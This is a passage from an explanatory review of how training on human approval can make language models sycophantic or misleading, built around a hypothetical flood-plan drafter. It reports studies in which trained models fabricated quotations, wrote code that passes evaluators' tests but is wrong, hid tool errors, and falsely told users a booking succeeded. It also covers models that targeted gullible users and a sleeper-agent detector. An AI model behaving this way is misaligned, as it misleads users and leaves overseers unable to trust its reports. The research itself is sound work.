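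Their paper also conjectures that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote a message also rates the answers, because that person may share the mistake in it. An example would be residents who complain to the council and then vote on its reply. The conjecture is untested, but who rates the answers does seem to matter. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable response to invalid moral and personal claims, by 2.3 percentage points, whereas Chatbot Arena's voters strongly favoured agreement. Higher stakes had no consistent effect. Between low-stakes and high-stakes conversations, the overall preference for agreement rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in the Anthropic data. Citizens may therefore not become more willing to hear bad news just because a decision is important.

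### How often the gap appears

Shapira and colleagues tested whether real reward models have this bias, using factual questions to which a user had added an opinion or "Are you sure?" For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. Three openly available reward models, with about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, scored the answers. The supportive answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, and the largest reward model did no better than the others.

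The researchers then used best-of-N selection on answers from a different model. Selecting from more candidates made sycophantic answers more common where agreement had the higher average score, and less common where correction did. The model was also more sycophantic after training with reinforcement learning.

These results support the predicted direction of change, but the 30% to 40% figure is less certain. The two sets of answers came from different instructions, so the reward models may have partly rewarded an encouraging or confident style. In some of the prompts listed in the paper, the user suggests the right answer, and another prompt asks for the model's favourite colour. If the total includes such prompts, some of the gaps do not reflect a reward for false answers.

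*One Bias After Another* (2026) reports results for five newer reward models. When a model initially preferred the right answer, a user's wrong suggestion reversed that preference in 12% to 87% of cases, depending on the model and the set of questions. An operator would therefore have to test the particular reward model it planned to use.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy in three families of open models at every stage of training, using three tests. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterward. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. After preference training, the model Tülu 3 agreed with users' opinions more often (92%, up from 85%) but gave up correct answers less often (45%, down from 51%).

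These results are consistent with the formula, which allows for small changes and for changes in either direction. They don't confirm it, because Yang and colleagues did not measure reward gaps, and their models learned directly from preferences without a separate reward model. But the results count against the assumption that approval training usually produces a large increase. In another model family, OLMo 3, agreement with users' opinions rose from 82% to 94% after the preference stage, during training that rewarded verifiably correct answers.

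### Subtracting the bias

If operators can detect an unwanted behaviour, they can lower the score of drafts that show it. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from making sycophancy more common:

penalty = the larger of 0 and ln(m₁ ÷ m₀) ÷ β

In the flood example the penalty is one unit, the amount that omission had added to the score. The share of drafts that omit the levy returns to 20%. Among those drafts, and among the drafts that mention the levy, the relative frequencies are the same as under ordinary RLHF. Of all the drafters that omit the levy no more often than the starting model, this one is closest to the drafter that RLHF would have produced without the penalty. The operators could set a larger penalty if they considered 20% too high. If residents already rated drafts lower for omitting the levy, the formula would set the penalty at zero.

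The calculation assumes a reliable detector. Checking a draft for "£150 a year" is easy, but a drafter could satisfy that check by putting the figure in an appendix. Shapira and colleagues warn that stance is often implicit or conveyed by selective framing, and that optimizing against an imperfect detector can exploit its errors. They did not test their penalty, though they cite an experiment in which Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward. *One Bias After Another* instead describes removing the part of a reward model's internal activity associated with agreement. On one set of questions, this reduced how often a model accepted wrong suggestions from 36.5% to 16%. On another set, it increased a different model's rate from 75.6% to 88.7%.

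### When the reward model itself is wrong

The effects described so far could occur even if the reward model predicted residents' votes perfectly. A real reward model also makes mistakes, and optimization favors drafts that those mistakes overrate. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model in place of human judges because collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive. They trained smaller reward models on the large model's choices, optimized language models against the smaller ones, and tracked how the large model's score changed.

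That score first rose and then fell, even as the small models' scores kept climbing. For best-of-N selection it followed

large model's score = d(a − b × d)

where a and b are constants and d measures how far the chosen outputs have moved from the starting model's. More precisely, d is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which for best-of-N is ln N − (N − 1) ÷ N. The curve peaks at d = a ÷ 2b, and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 candidates, and it still held at 60,000. Larger reward models and more data reduced the problem, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance. A small town might struggle to collect that many votes on flood plans.

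Collecting more votes raises the best achievable gain, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a much larger stand-in for the judges and up to 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In its simplest form, that rule implies that going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the gain by only about 40%. They left tests with human preferences to future work.

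*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall without a separate reward model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports it on school mathematics problems, where an answer key determines which answers are correct. Accuracy eventually dropped as best-of-N selection considered more candidates, but subtracting an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty from each score removed the drop.

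But a decline is not inevitable. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies four possible patterns: steady improvement, a rise then a fall, a fall then a rise, and immediate decline. Errors in the reward model matter when they favour some drafts over others. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a simple harmless error, where the reward model overrates every output by the same amount and so still ranks them correctly.

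These curves are weak evidence about the missing levy. The experiments with stand-in judges treat the large model's verdict as the truth, which amounts to assuming that residents' votes are always right. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out the gap between what raters choose and what they want, including cases where an option only appears to match their wishes. Votes for a flood plan that omits the levy might keep rising, without a peak that operators could take as a warning.

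### Fresh votes and new behaviour

The theorems about amplification assume a fixed reward, but a town could keep collecting votes and retraining its reward model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, cites work by Wolf and colleagues finding that repeated retraining slows over-optimization, though each round helps less. New votes correct the reward model's mistakes about what residents prefer, but the preferences themselves change only if residents have learned something since the last vote, for instance because the first bills for the levy have arrived.

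The theorem about training also assumes that training finds the best trade-off between a high score and staying close to the starting model. Real algorithms only approximate this trade-off, so the 83% prediction applies to an ideal drafter under known optimization pressure. The figure for an actual drafter could be higher or lower.

Most importantly, the formula can only reweight drafts that the starting model might write. If the model would never call the levy a "resilience credit", the probability of that phrase stays zero at any pressure. Real models usually give an odd phrase a tiny probability rather than zero, and reinforcement learning proceeds in small steps, each starting from the model the last one produced. Training could therefore make a very rare habit common if each step towards it pleased voters a little more. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to actively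 manipulate a reward model, and warned that their curves might not hold for more capable ones.

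## Whether approval training teaches models to mislead their evaluators

The formulas for amplification describe how training makes a drafter's existing habits more or less common. They don't show that misleading people is one of those habits, or that it would work on real evaluators. Discussions of this question often treat three claims as one, though each needs different evidence.

This section examines the claim that training a model on human approval leads people to approve more of its wrong outputs, even when nobody has asked it to mislead them. Nobody disputes that language models can mislead people when told to. Wen and colleagues point out that Sharma and colleagues prompted their model to deceive the human judges in their experiments. A far more ambitious claim is that models intend to deceive, as in the hypothetical case of an AI that behaves well until it can take power.

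### A test with real evaluators

Testing this claim requires tasks with known right answers and evaluators who don't know them. Wen and colleagues used two such tasks. The first used reading-comprehension questions from QuALITY about passages of around 5,000 tokens (nearly 4,000 words). The researchers reduced each question to two options, the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to choose one and argue for it. The second used programming problems from APPS, a collection in which each problem comes with tests, 34 on average. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of them.

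Both models had seven billion parameters. The researchers first trained them to imitate good examples, then optimized them against an automatic stand-in for human judgment. For reading, they tried a task-specific reward model trained on people's verdicts on arguments about QuALITY questions, and a general one trained on Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human ratings to train a reward model for programming, so they studied how people check programs. In a pilot, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers gave a program full marks if it passed the two easiest tests. This crude score matched human verdicts almost as well as one person's verdicts matched another's, with correlations of 0.59 and 0.63 respectively.

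People then judged outputs from before and after this training, without knowing which were which. For the reading task, 35 experienced readers had the passage and three minutes to judge each answer. For the programming task, 10 students who knew Python had ten minutes and could run the code on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments. The researchers had already dropped recruits who did badly in a practice round, including some who simply agreed with the model.

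| Task and training score | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three cases, so the extra approval was mostly undeserved. Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that evaluators judged to be right, only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators wrongly accepted 58.5% of the trained model's answers to these questions, more than the 50% expected from random guessing.

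The evaluators put no less effort into checking the trained model's work. Readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code (558 seconds, against 540). The error rate rose for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reward model, 76% with the general one and 90% in programming, so the result did not come from a few gullible people. The programming result is the least secure statistically, because it depends on ten people and its p-value of 0.049 is just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

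### What made the wrong answers convincing

The reading model invented evidence even before approval training, but the evidence was sometimes nonsensical or supported the other answer. After training, the invented evidence made sense and supported the answer the model was defending. In a question about open-access journals, the trained model defended a wrong answer with a made-up quotation full of economic figures, and the evaluator cited the figures as a reason for agreeing. The model also quoted real fragments of the passage selectively, which could mislead even a reader who looked them up. Its arguments became more consistent too. In one case before training, the model started by defending option A but drifted into defending option B, so the evaluator noticed something was wrong.

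In programming, the trained model's wrong programs could pass all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, although those tests were not used in training. One such program passed only 26.8% of the official tests. The untrained model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3% of them but failed the evaluator's first test. The trained model also wrote more tangled code with fewer separate, named parts, which led evaluators to rely more on their tests and less on reading the program. It also made fewer of the obvious mistakes that evaluators look for first.

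As a control, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct. Accuracy improved, and the false positive rate rose much less. The explanations in the reading task remained unconvincing because the models weren't rewarded for good ones, and evaluators often said they were unsure. Reinforcement learning with an accurate score did not have the same effect, so the flawed score seems to have caused the problem.

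They also tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It was nearly perfect at spotting flawed programs from a "sleeper agent", a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write such programs in response to a particular trigger. On the approval-trained programming model, it did little better than guessing. An operator therefore can't assume that a detector that catches deliberately trained deception will also catch deception learned from approval training. One possible reason is that the approval-trained model may have no internal representation of its answer being wrong, and so no sign of deceit to detect.

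### The missing story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) meant to build on this experiment but found serious problems in its code. Their critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, appeared in the blog track of ICLR, the machine-learning conference that had published the original paper a year earlier.

In the reading task, the reward models saw only the question, the two options and the model's argument, not the story, so they could not tell a real quotation from an invented one. The answering model saw only the first 482 tokens of the story because the code cut off the rest. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened stories contained enough information to answer the questions, and in 86–88% of cases it judged that they did not. In those cases, the answering model could only guess and argue persuasively for its guess. When the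 critics reran the original code, the trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time, which suggests that it was no longer answering the questions.

They then fixed the setup for the general reward model. They gave the whole story to both models, replaced LLaMA-2 with Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before it answered. They also rewrote the prompts, telling the reward model to distrust any quotation that a checker had not matched to the story. With these changes, the model could win approval by answering correctly, and approval training raised its accuracy from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, accuracy had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

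Another run complicates this explanation. Chandna and colleagues kept the newer model and the new prompts but again cut the stories and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed near chance, as they expected, but they no longer saw reward hacking, which they defined as a rising training score combined with falling accuracy. Their summary attributes the original reward hacking "entirely" to the missing text. Since missing text alone did not cause it in this run, the older model or the original prompts must have contributed. Chandna and colleagues didn't test these separately.

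Chandna and colleagues also use a definition of reward hacking that is narrower than the claim they were testing. If a model's arguments become more convincing while its accuracy stays the same, people will approve more wrong answers, but the definition would not count this as reward hacking. Only human evaluators could settle whether this happened, and the researchers did not repeat the human study.

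They didn't rerun the task-specific reward model or the programming experiment either. They found that the code cut off roughly a third of the programming problems and limited answers to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read programs. But they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result.

### The reply, and what survives

The December 2025 LessWrong version of the critique included a reply from Wen and colleagues, who said that the flaws in the reward models were deliberate. The experiment was a "model organism", a system that researchers build to display a failure so that they can study it. They still considered the effect on human evaluators unintended, because they had not prompted the model to deceive people, trained it on examples of deception or explicitly rewarded deception. They said that hiding the story from the reward model imitated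 supervisors who have no time to check a long text. They also said that popular training software commonly shortens inputs, and that although the leading laboratories can perhaps afford longer ones, many other companies can't.

The reply is reasonable about intention, since developers use flawed scores without wanting the results, and a flawed score is not an instruction to deceive. It is less convincing about realism. The original paper described a standard RLHF pipeline, but few developers would knowingly train a model to answer questions about stories it can't see. The earlier research that Wen and colleagues cite as a precedent for hiding the story also gave its judges help, such as debates between models and a tool that verified quotations.

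Chandna and colleagues add that the paper never mentions these features of the setup. That is slightly too strong, because a table in the paper's appendix lists the reward model's inputs, and the story is not among them. But the table also omits the story from the answering model's inputs, even though that model saw part of it, so a reader could hardly have discovered the problem from the table.

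The human judgments are still valid. People with limited time approved many more wrong answers after the training, and no one has shown that Wen and colleagues miscounted them. The reading result supports the conclusion that training can make a model's false answers more persuasive if the training score can't distinguish true answers from false ones and the model usually can't find the true one. It doesn't show that approval training usually does this, and the 24-point figure is a poor guide to the size of the effect elsewhere. The programming result is weakened less, but it comes from ten evaluators, and nobody has repeated it with the full problem descriptions.

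The second premise of the argument about drafters, that misleading raters is one way to win their approval when they can't check an output, still holds as stated. But how often a drafter would mislead them depends on its other ways to win approval. If the river town's drafter can find a cheaper way to protect the same houses, and residents can recognize the improvement, training may reward better plans. In the original example, the drafter can change only the wording, so leaving out the levy is one of the few ways to raise acceptance.

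### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Evaluators often see a report of some work without seeing the work itself. A reward model that judges arguments about a story it can't see is an extreme case. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed this problem mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, so their conclusions don't depend on the code that Chandna and colleagues criticized.

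For any course of events, let G be its true value to the evaluator and G_obs the value she expects it to have, given the part she can see. Lang and colleagues define two errors:

overestimate E⁺ = the larger of 0 and G_obs − G

underestimate E⁻ = the larger of 0 and G − G_obs

Now average each quantity over everything a model does. Call the average true value J and the average apparent value J_obs. Ordinary RLHF maximizes J_obs, because the evaluator can reward only what she believes happened. The definitions imply that

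J_obs = J + average E⁺ − average E⁻

A model can therefore look better by being better, by making the evaluator overestimate it more, or by making her underestimate it less. Lang and colleagues name two failures, each measured against a reference model:

- Deceptive inflation: the evaluator overestimates the model more on average, and its apparent value is higher.
- Overjustification: the evaluator underestimates the model less on average, but its true value is lower.

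Suppose a flood plan that discloses a new levy is worth 10 to residents and looks worth 10. A plan that doesn't mention the levy is worth only 9, because households can't budget for it, but looks worth 13. A drafter that switches to the second plan commits deceptive inflation. Now suppose the drafter can choose what to build. An upstream reservoir would be worth 10, but doubtful residents think it would be worth 6. A concrete wall that everyone can inspect is worth 8 and looks worth 8. Choosing the wall is overjustification, because the town gives up some protection to get a plan whose value residents can see.

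By the main theorem, a model that looks best but isn't must commit at least one of these failures relative to a model that is best but doesn't look it. The model that looks best has a higher J_obs and a lower J, so by the equation above, its average E⁺ minus its average E⁻ must be larger. It must therefore have a higher average E⁺ or a lower average E⁻. A higher E⁺ together with the higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and a lower E⁻ together with the lower J is overjustification.

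The theorem assumes that the same events always look the same to the evaluator, that she chooses according to the value she expects, and that training has unlimited data and finds the best-scoring model. It doesn't predict how large either failure will be, and it doesn't cover cases where the plan that looks best really is the best.

Whether approval training teaches a model to hide errors depends largely on how evaluators interpret missing information. In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, an AI assistant installs software and can suppress its error messages. When the user sees no message, she may suspect a hidden failure, or she may assume that the assistant never tried. Training teaches the assistant to hide errors if she is trusting enough, but stops rewarding this once she is suspicious enough. In a small simulation, the change came exactly where the theory predicted. But in another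 example, a user who is too suspicious of an empty log teaches the assistant to fill it with detail that she would rather not read.

An evaluator who knew exactly how a model behaves, and reasoned perfectly, could correct for the model's tendencies without seeing each piece of work, so apparent and true value would match on average. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic, but it suggests why a published record of how often a drafter omits costs would help residents.

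Lang and colleagues also tried training that takes the evaluator's limited view into account. Ordinary training led to the wrong action in all four of their small tests, while the adjusted version led to the best action in three, one of them by luck. The adjustment requires knowing what the evaluator believes when she sees a given report, which no operator would know for a whole town. Even perfect knowledge of her beliefs is sometimes not enough. If a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant was suppressing errors, nobody can tell from her choices how much she minds the suppression.

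### Annotators and users

Discussions of human feedback often don't distinguish between annotators, who are paid to judge a model's outputs, and users, who rate the answers to their own requests, for example with a thumbs-up button. A model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge it, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. But a user's messages reveal a good deal about her, including what she wants to hear.

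Chandna and colleagues rely on this distinction. They doubt that the reading experiment shows much about ordinary training on annotators' ratings, but they accept that optimizing for approval creates an incentive to mislead. They add that user feedback has already caused the problem in commercial systems. OpenAI suspected the same kind of feedback of worsening its GPT-4o update.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied the riskier kind. Carroll also co-wrote the critique of Wen and colleagues. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a safety-trained model that behaved well in nearly all of their tests. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. After each round, the researchers trained the model on the replies rated especially good or bad.

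The model learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds. In one setting, a user asked for help booking a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the error. Admitting the failure tended to earn a poor rating. The model learned to say it had booked the ticket, carry on as though nothing had gone wrong, or question whether the trip was a good idea. When users asked for advice about something harmful, it learned to leave out the bad consequences. On political questions, it inferred the user's opinion and agreed strongly, even with extreme views, although it had already agreed a great deal before training.

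These simulated users all rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic in some of the settings, so Williams and colleagues ran a version in which only 2% of the users seeking therapy-like support rewarded it. The model learned to encourage the harmful wishes of this 2% while giving everyone else appropriate advice. These users' background descriptions implied that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the model still targeted them in tests without those descriptions.

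This kind of targeting is hard to detect. If a model misled every member of a 2% minority and nobody else, an inspector reading 100 random conversations would find about two misleading ones. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original.

The obvious remedies did not work reliably. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Williams and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training, which helped in some settings. In the booking task, the model stopped claiming success but learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to recognize as a fault. If the river town's council removed every draft that misstated the levy, its drafter might likewise learn to steer citizens away from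 the topic.

All the users were simulated, and the researchers wrote the prompts that led users to reward bad behaviour. The experiment can therefore show what a model learns from such people but not how many of them exist. Williams and colleagues reply that a small minority is enough. They also cite the human study by Wen and colleagues as evidence that real people can be fooled in similar ways, though the later critique weakens that support. Harmful behaviour also increased in Google's Gemma-2 models, which had up to 27 billion parameters, so the result is not limited to one model.

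The experiments give ambiguous evidence about the models' intentions. When Williams and colleagues let a trained model reason in a hidden scratchpad, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and it often seemed willing to manipulate her for her own benefit. But a model's written reasoning may not reflect the process that produced its answer, and the researchers draw no firm conclusion.

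A town could end up with either kind of feedback. If every resident reads the same flood plan, the drafter is like a model rated by annotators, and an omission raises approval only if it works on enough residents. If the town also provides a chatbot that explains the plan to each resident and learns from their reactions, the chatbot is trained on user feedback. It could mention the levy to residents who ask about public spending and leave it out for those who seem easily discouraged, and someone who examined only the published plan would not detect this.

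### Misleading people with true statements

Most of the experiments so far involve false claims, such as an invented quotation or a booking that never happened. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) covers a wider range, building on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's use of "bullshit" to mean statements made without regard for their truth. The paper proposes a Bullshit Index to measure a model's indifference to truth and sorts the behaviour into four forms: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering.

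Paltering means misleading people with true statements. The flood plan that omits the levy is an example, and a fact-checker reading it line by line would approve it.

The researchers tested models on 2,400 scenarios covering 100 kinds of AI assistant, and on two other datasets, one about political neutrality. They found that RLHF made the behaviour significantly worse. In political contexts, the most common form was weasel words, vague phrases that avoid a definite commitment. This suggests that a flood plan might more often promise "appropriate contributions from the community" than give a false price.

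Asking a model to reason step by step before it answered also increased empty rhetoric and paltering. In the repaired reading experiment, by contrast, the model reasoned first and became more accurate. The tasks may explain the difference, because a question about a story has a right answer that careful reasoning can find, while a request to recommend or defend something also lets a model use its reasoning to build a better case. The human study by Wen and colleagues, despite its faults, remains more direct evidence of how many readers come away with false beliefs, which an index of indifference to truth does not measure.

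### Training with automated graders

As of 2026, human approval is only one of the training signals developers use. Many, including OLMo 3's developers, also reward answers that a program can check, such as a solution that matches an answer key or code that passes its tests. Developers rarely publish how much weight each signal has in a commercial model, so it is hard to say how much of a current model's behaviour comes from approval.

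Automated grading does not remove the problem by itself. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, an automated grader supplied the training score throughout, and the model misled people far more when the grader ran two tests than when it ran them all. The difference came from how much of the task the grader checked, and people who write two or three simple tests have the same weakness as an automated grader that runs two.

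Developers' safety reports, known as system cards, describe deceptive behaviour too. According to Lang and colleagues, OpenAI's card for o1, a reasoning model from 2024, shows that the model sometimes knowingly gave incorrect information or left out important information. This is evidence that commercial models behave this way, but it does not identify the cause. Approval training, automated rewards and the model's initial training text could all have contributed.

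A council could automatically grade parts of a flood plan, such as whether the total matches the engineers' estimate and whether the risk figures match the latest map. Each check removes one way for the drafter to win votes by misinforming people. But no program can settle whether the protection is worth its price to each household, so residents would still have to score the drafter on that question.

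## AI systems already trained or selected on votes and endorsements

Researchers have already trained or selected a few AI systems on votes and endorsements, and one now writes for the public every day. None of them drafts policy. They differ in how much the voters knew about what they were voting on, which matters because the flood plan that omits the levy depends on voters not knowing about the levy.

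### A rule that players voted on after living under it

In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues trained a system at DeepMind to design a rule for sharing money that players would vote for. In each round of a game, four players received coins and chose how many to put into a shared fund, which then grew by 60%. The rule divided the fund among the players, who also kept any coins they had held back. One player always received ten coins per round, while the other three each received between two and ten, depending on the game.

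The researchers tested the AI's rule against three older ideas of fairness. The strict egalitarian rule splits the fund equally, and the libertarian rule pays each player 1.6 times what they put in. The liberal egalitarian rule bases payouts on the fraction of their own coins that players contribute, so giving two coins out of two earns as much as giving ten out of ten. If the richer player contributes five of his ten coins and each poorer player contributes both of hers, the fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6, and the three rules divide it very differently.

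| Rule | Richer player (put in 5) | Each poorer player (put in 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Each rule had a weakness that emerged during play. Under equal splitting, players could take a share without contributing, and contributions fell from round to round. The libertarian rule encouraged contributions but kept the poorer players poor. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the poorer players quickly learned to contribute, but the richer player had little to gain by contributing more and didn't.

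Koster and colleagues first trained neural networks to imitate how people played and voted, because training the system on live games would have cost too much. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusted the sharing rule to win the votes of these simulated players. The researchers tested the resulting rule on new people, added their games to the data and trained again.

In the final tests, people played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival rule. They knew the rules only as referees A and B, and had to learn how each worked by playing. After each round, they saw what every player had contributed and received. They then voted on which referee to keep for a final set of paid rounds, and each referee's chance of being kept equalled its share of the group's votes. The AI's rule won 66.2% of votes against the strict egalitarian rule (513 of 776), 60.8% against the libertarian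 rule (450 of 740) and 54.5% against the liberal egalitarian rule (951 of 1,744). In the most unequal games, it had no reliable lead over the liberal egalitarian rule, winning 47.4% of the vote.

The AI's rule for sharing the fund also beat rules designed by humans. The researchers trained 61 former players for about an hour, then paid them £2 for every vote their own rule attracted. Of 244 new players, 63.3% preferred the AI's rule. The human designers had given poorer players too little credit for contributing most of what they had. The AI's rule was broadly liberal egalitarian, but it returned almost nothing to players who put in less than about half of their coins.

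Koster and colleagues trained another rule on simulated players who maximized their own earnings instead of imitating people. When endowments were unequal, this rule paid out mainly to the three poorer players. It lost to the rule trained on human behaviour, which 57.2% of players preferred, even though the poorer players had three of the four votes. It lost even in the most unequal games. The richer player, who was getting little back, soon stopped contributing, which left the poorer players with a bigger share of a much smaller fund. If he has ten of the group's sixteen coins and withholds them all, the others can put in at most six, which grow to 9.6, or 3.2 coins each.

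Players could vote against this rule because they had already watched the fund shrink. If they had only read descriptions of the two rules, they might have voted for it, since a promise to give most of the money to the poorer players would appeal to three voters in four.

Approval training worked well here, but under unusually favourable conditions. The system could vary only how it divided the coins and wrote no text, so it could not win votes by leaving something out. To match the experiment, the river town would have to live under each flood plan for a few years, pay for both and then vote. The richer player could also protect himself by keeping his coins, but residents of a street that the embankment floods would have no similar way to protect themselves. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favour a majority at a minority's expense, and say their results don't support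 government by AI.

### Statements chosen for endorsement

In 2024, DeepMind researchers introduced the Habermas Machine, named after Jürgen Habermas, a theorist of public deliberation. Up to five people write down their opinions on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The system drafts a statement of their common ground, they criticize the draft, and the system revises it.

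*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains how the system chooses its wording. One language model writes a set of candidate statements, for example 32. A second model reads each participant's opinion and predicts how that person would rank the candidates. The system combines these predicted rankings as if they were ballots in a ranked-choice election, then shows the group the winner or the top few.

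This simulated election contributed more to the groups' high endorsement than any other part of the system. It is a form of best-of-N selection that uses a whole group's predicted ballots instead of a single score. The model that predicted the rankings was small and dated, but it did better than a large general-purpose model because the researchers had trained it on participants' own rankings. A council could probably build something similar without the latest technology if it had enough of its residents' votes to train the model on.

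*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) reports that more than 5,700 people took part in the 2024 evaluations and that more than 56% preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators. Participants also saw the AI's statements as more impartial, and groups were less divided afterwards. The researchers found similar shifts of opinion in a demographically representative sample of the UK.

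The Habermas Machine took minority opinions into account, even though a system that seeks endorsement might be expected to side with the majority. Its first statements gave minority opinions about as much weight as their share of the group, and its revised statements gave them more. Tessler and colleagues point out that operators can also change how the system counts the predicted ballots, for instance to amplify minorities. The treatment of minorities is therefore partly the operators' choice, and they would have to justify it to the public.

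Participants were good judges of whether a statement expressed what they thought, but they were less well placed to judge whether its factual claims were true. Tessler and colleagues say that the original design "deliberately bracketed" the quality of the information behind the discussion to focus on combining opinions fairly. If five residents all wrongly believed that the river had never flooded their street, a statement that repeated the error could win all five votes, and nobody could detect the mistake from the endorsement figures.

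Vagueness is another way to win endorsement. Few residents would object to "flood protection should be effective, affordable and fair", but it leaves out what to build and who pays. Tessler and colleagues found their system's statements informative in small groups, but warn that optimizing for endorsement in much larger groups might produce short, bland text.

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring this. The researchers run a public website where AI agents deliberate on behalf of their users, writing opinions and ranking one another's proposed statements. They compared ten ways of producing a single statement from the agents' opinions. Two AI judges scored the statements on whether the agents would recognize them as their own and on whether a policymaker could draft from them. No method came first on both measures. This supports the worry about bland drafts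 only weakly, because the comparison covered ten deliberations, no people judged the statements, and a trade-off between methods does not prove that seeking more approval makes a given method vaguer.

Low and colleagues also found a problem with letting AI agents stand in for voters. Opinions that agents wrote unprompted, using only their stored memory of their users, were more alike (average similarity 0.745, where 1 means identical in meaning) than opinions written after an interview on the topic (0.649). In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions opened with the same phrase. Only 33 opinions followed an interview, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But a council that polled such agents instead of residents could optimize its flood plan for the views a language model generates for a typical resident.

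### Campaign statements tuned on simulated voters

The Habermas Machine gives people back a version of their own opinions. An election campaign has more to gain from misleading people, because it has to win support from those who may know very little about the candidate. El and Zou (2025) studied election campaigns, advertising and social media in *Moloch's Bargain*. The title is their term for competitive success that a model achieves by behaving worse.

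The researchers gave the biographies of real candidates to two open models of about eight billion parameters, Qwen and Llama. For each candidate, a model wrote two campaign statements. Twenty simulated voters, played by GPT-4o-mini with different personas, read both statements, wrote down their thoughts and chose one. In the simpler form of training, the model learned to imitate the statements that most voters preferred. In the other form, it also learned to predict the voters' thoughts.

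The trained models competed against their untrained versions on about a thousand new candidates. GPT-4o compared the statements with the biographies to detect disinformation and populist rhetoric. The table gives the rates before and after training, with the relative increase in brackets.

| Model and training | Win rate against untrained model | Disinformation | Populist rhetoric |
|---|---|---|---|
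| Qwen, preferred statements | 52.4% | 5.7% to 7.0% (+22.3%) | 26.7% to 30.0% (+12.5%) |
| Qwen, with voters' thoughts | 53.0% | 5.7% to 7.2% (+26.8%) | 26.7% to 29.9% (+11.9%) |
| Llama, preferred statements | 54.2% | 5.1% to 6.4% (+26.2%) | 23.0% to 24.5% (+6.2%) |
| Llama, with voters' thoughts | 54.9% | 5.1% to 6.4% (+26.2%) | 23.0% to 25.0% (+8.5%) |

The relative increases in disinformation sound large because the starting rates were low. Training added 13 to 15 statements containing disinformation per thousand. The paper's abstract also mixes results from the two models, pairing Llama's 4.9% gain in vote share with Qwen's 22.3% increase in disinformation and 12.5% increase in populist rhetoric. Qwen's vote share rose only 2.4 points in the training run that produced those increases.

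Populist rhetoric is also a less serious fault than disinformation. One trained model wrote of "the radical progressive left's assault on our constitution". The phrase is inflammatory, but it doesn't necessarily give voters a false belief about the candidate.

The other two tasks suggest that bad behaviour and success are only loosely connected. When Qwen learned to write sales pitches by imitating the preferred ones, the share of its pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 0.9% to 1.4%, but its sales hardly changed. On social media, Llama became more engaging while its disinformation rate fell, from 7.8% to 5.5% in one version, whereas Qwen's rate nearly tripled, from 1.7% to 4.8%. A model can evidently find honest ways to please an audience, but these experiments don't explain why Llama found them and Qwen didn't.

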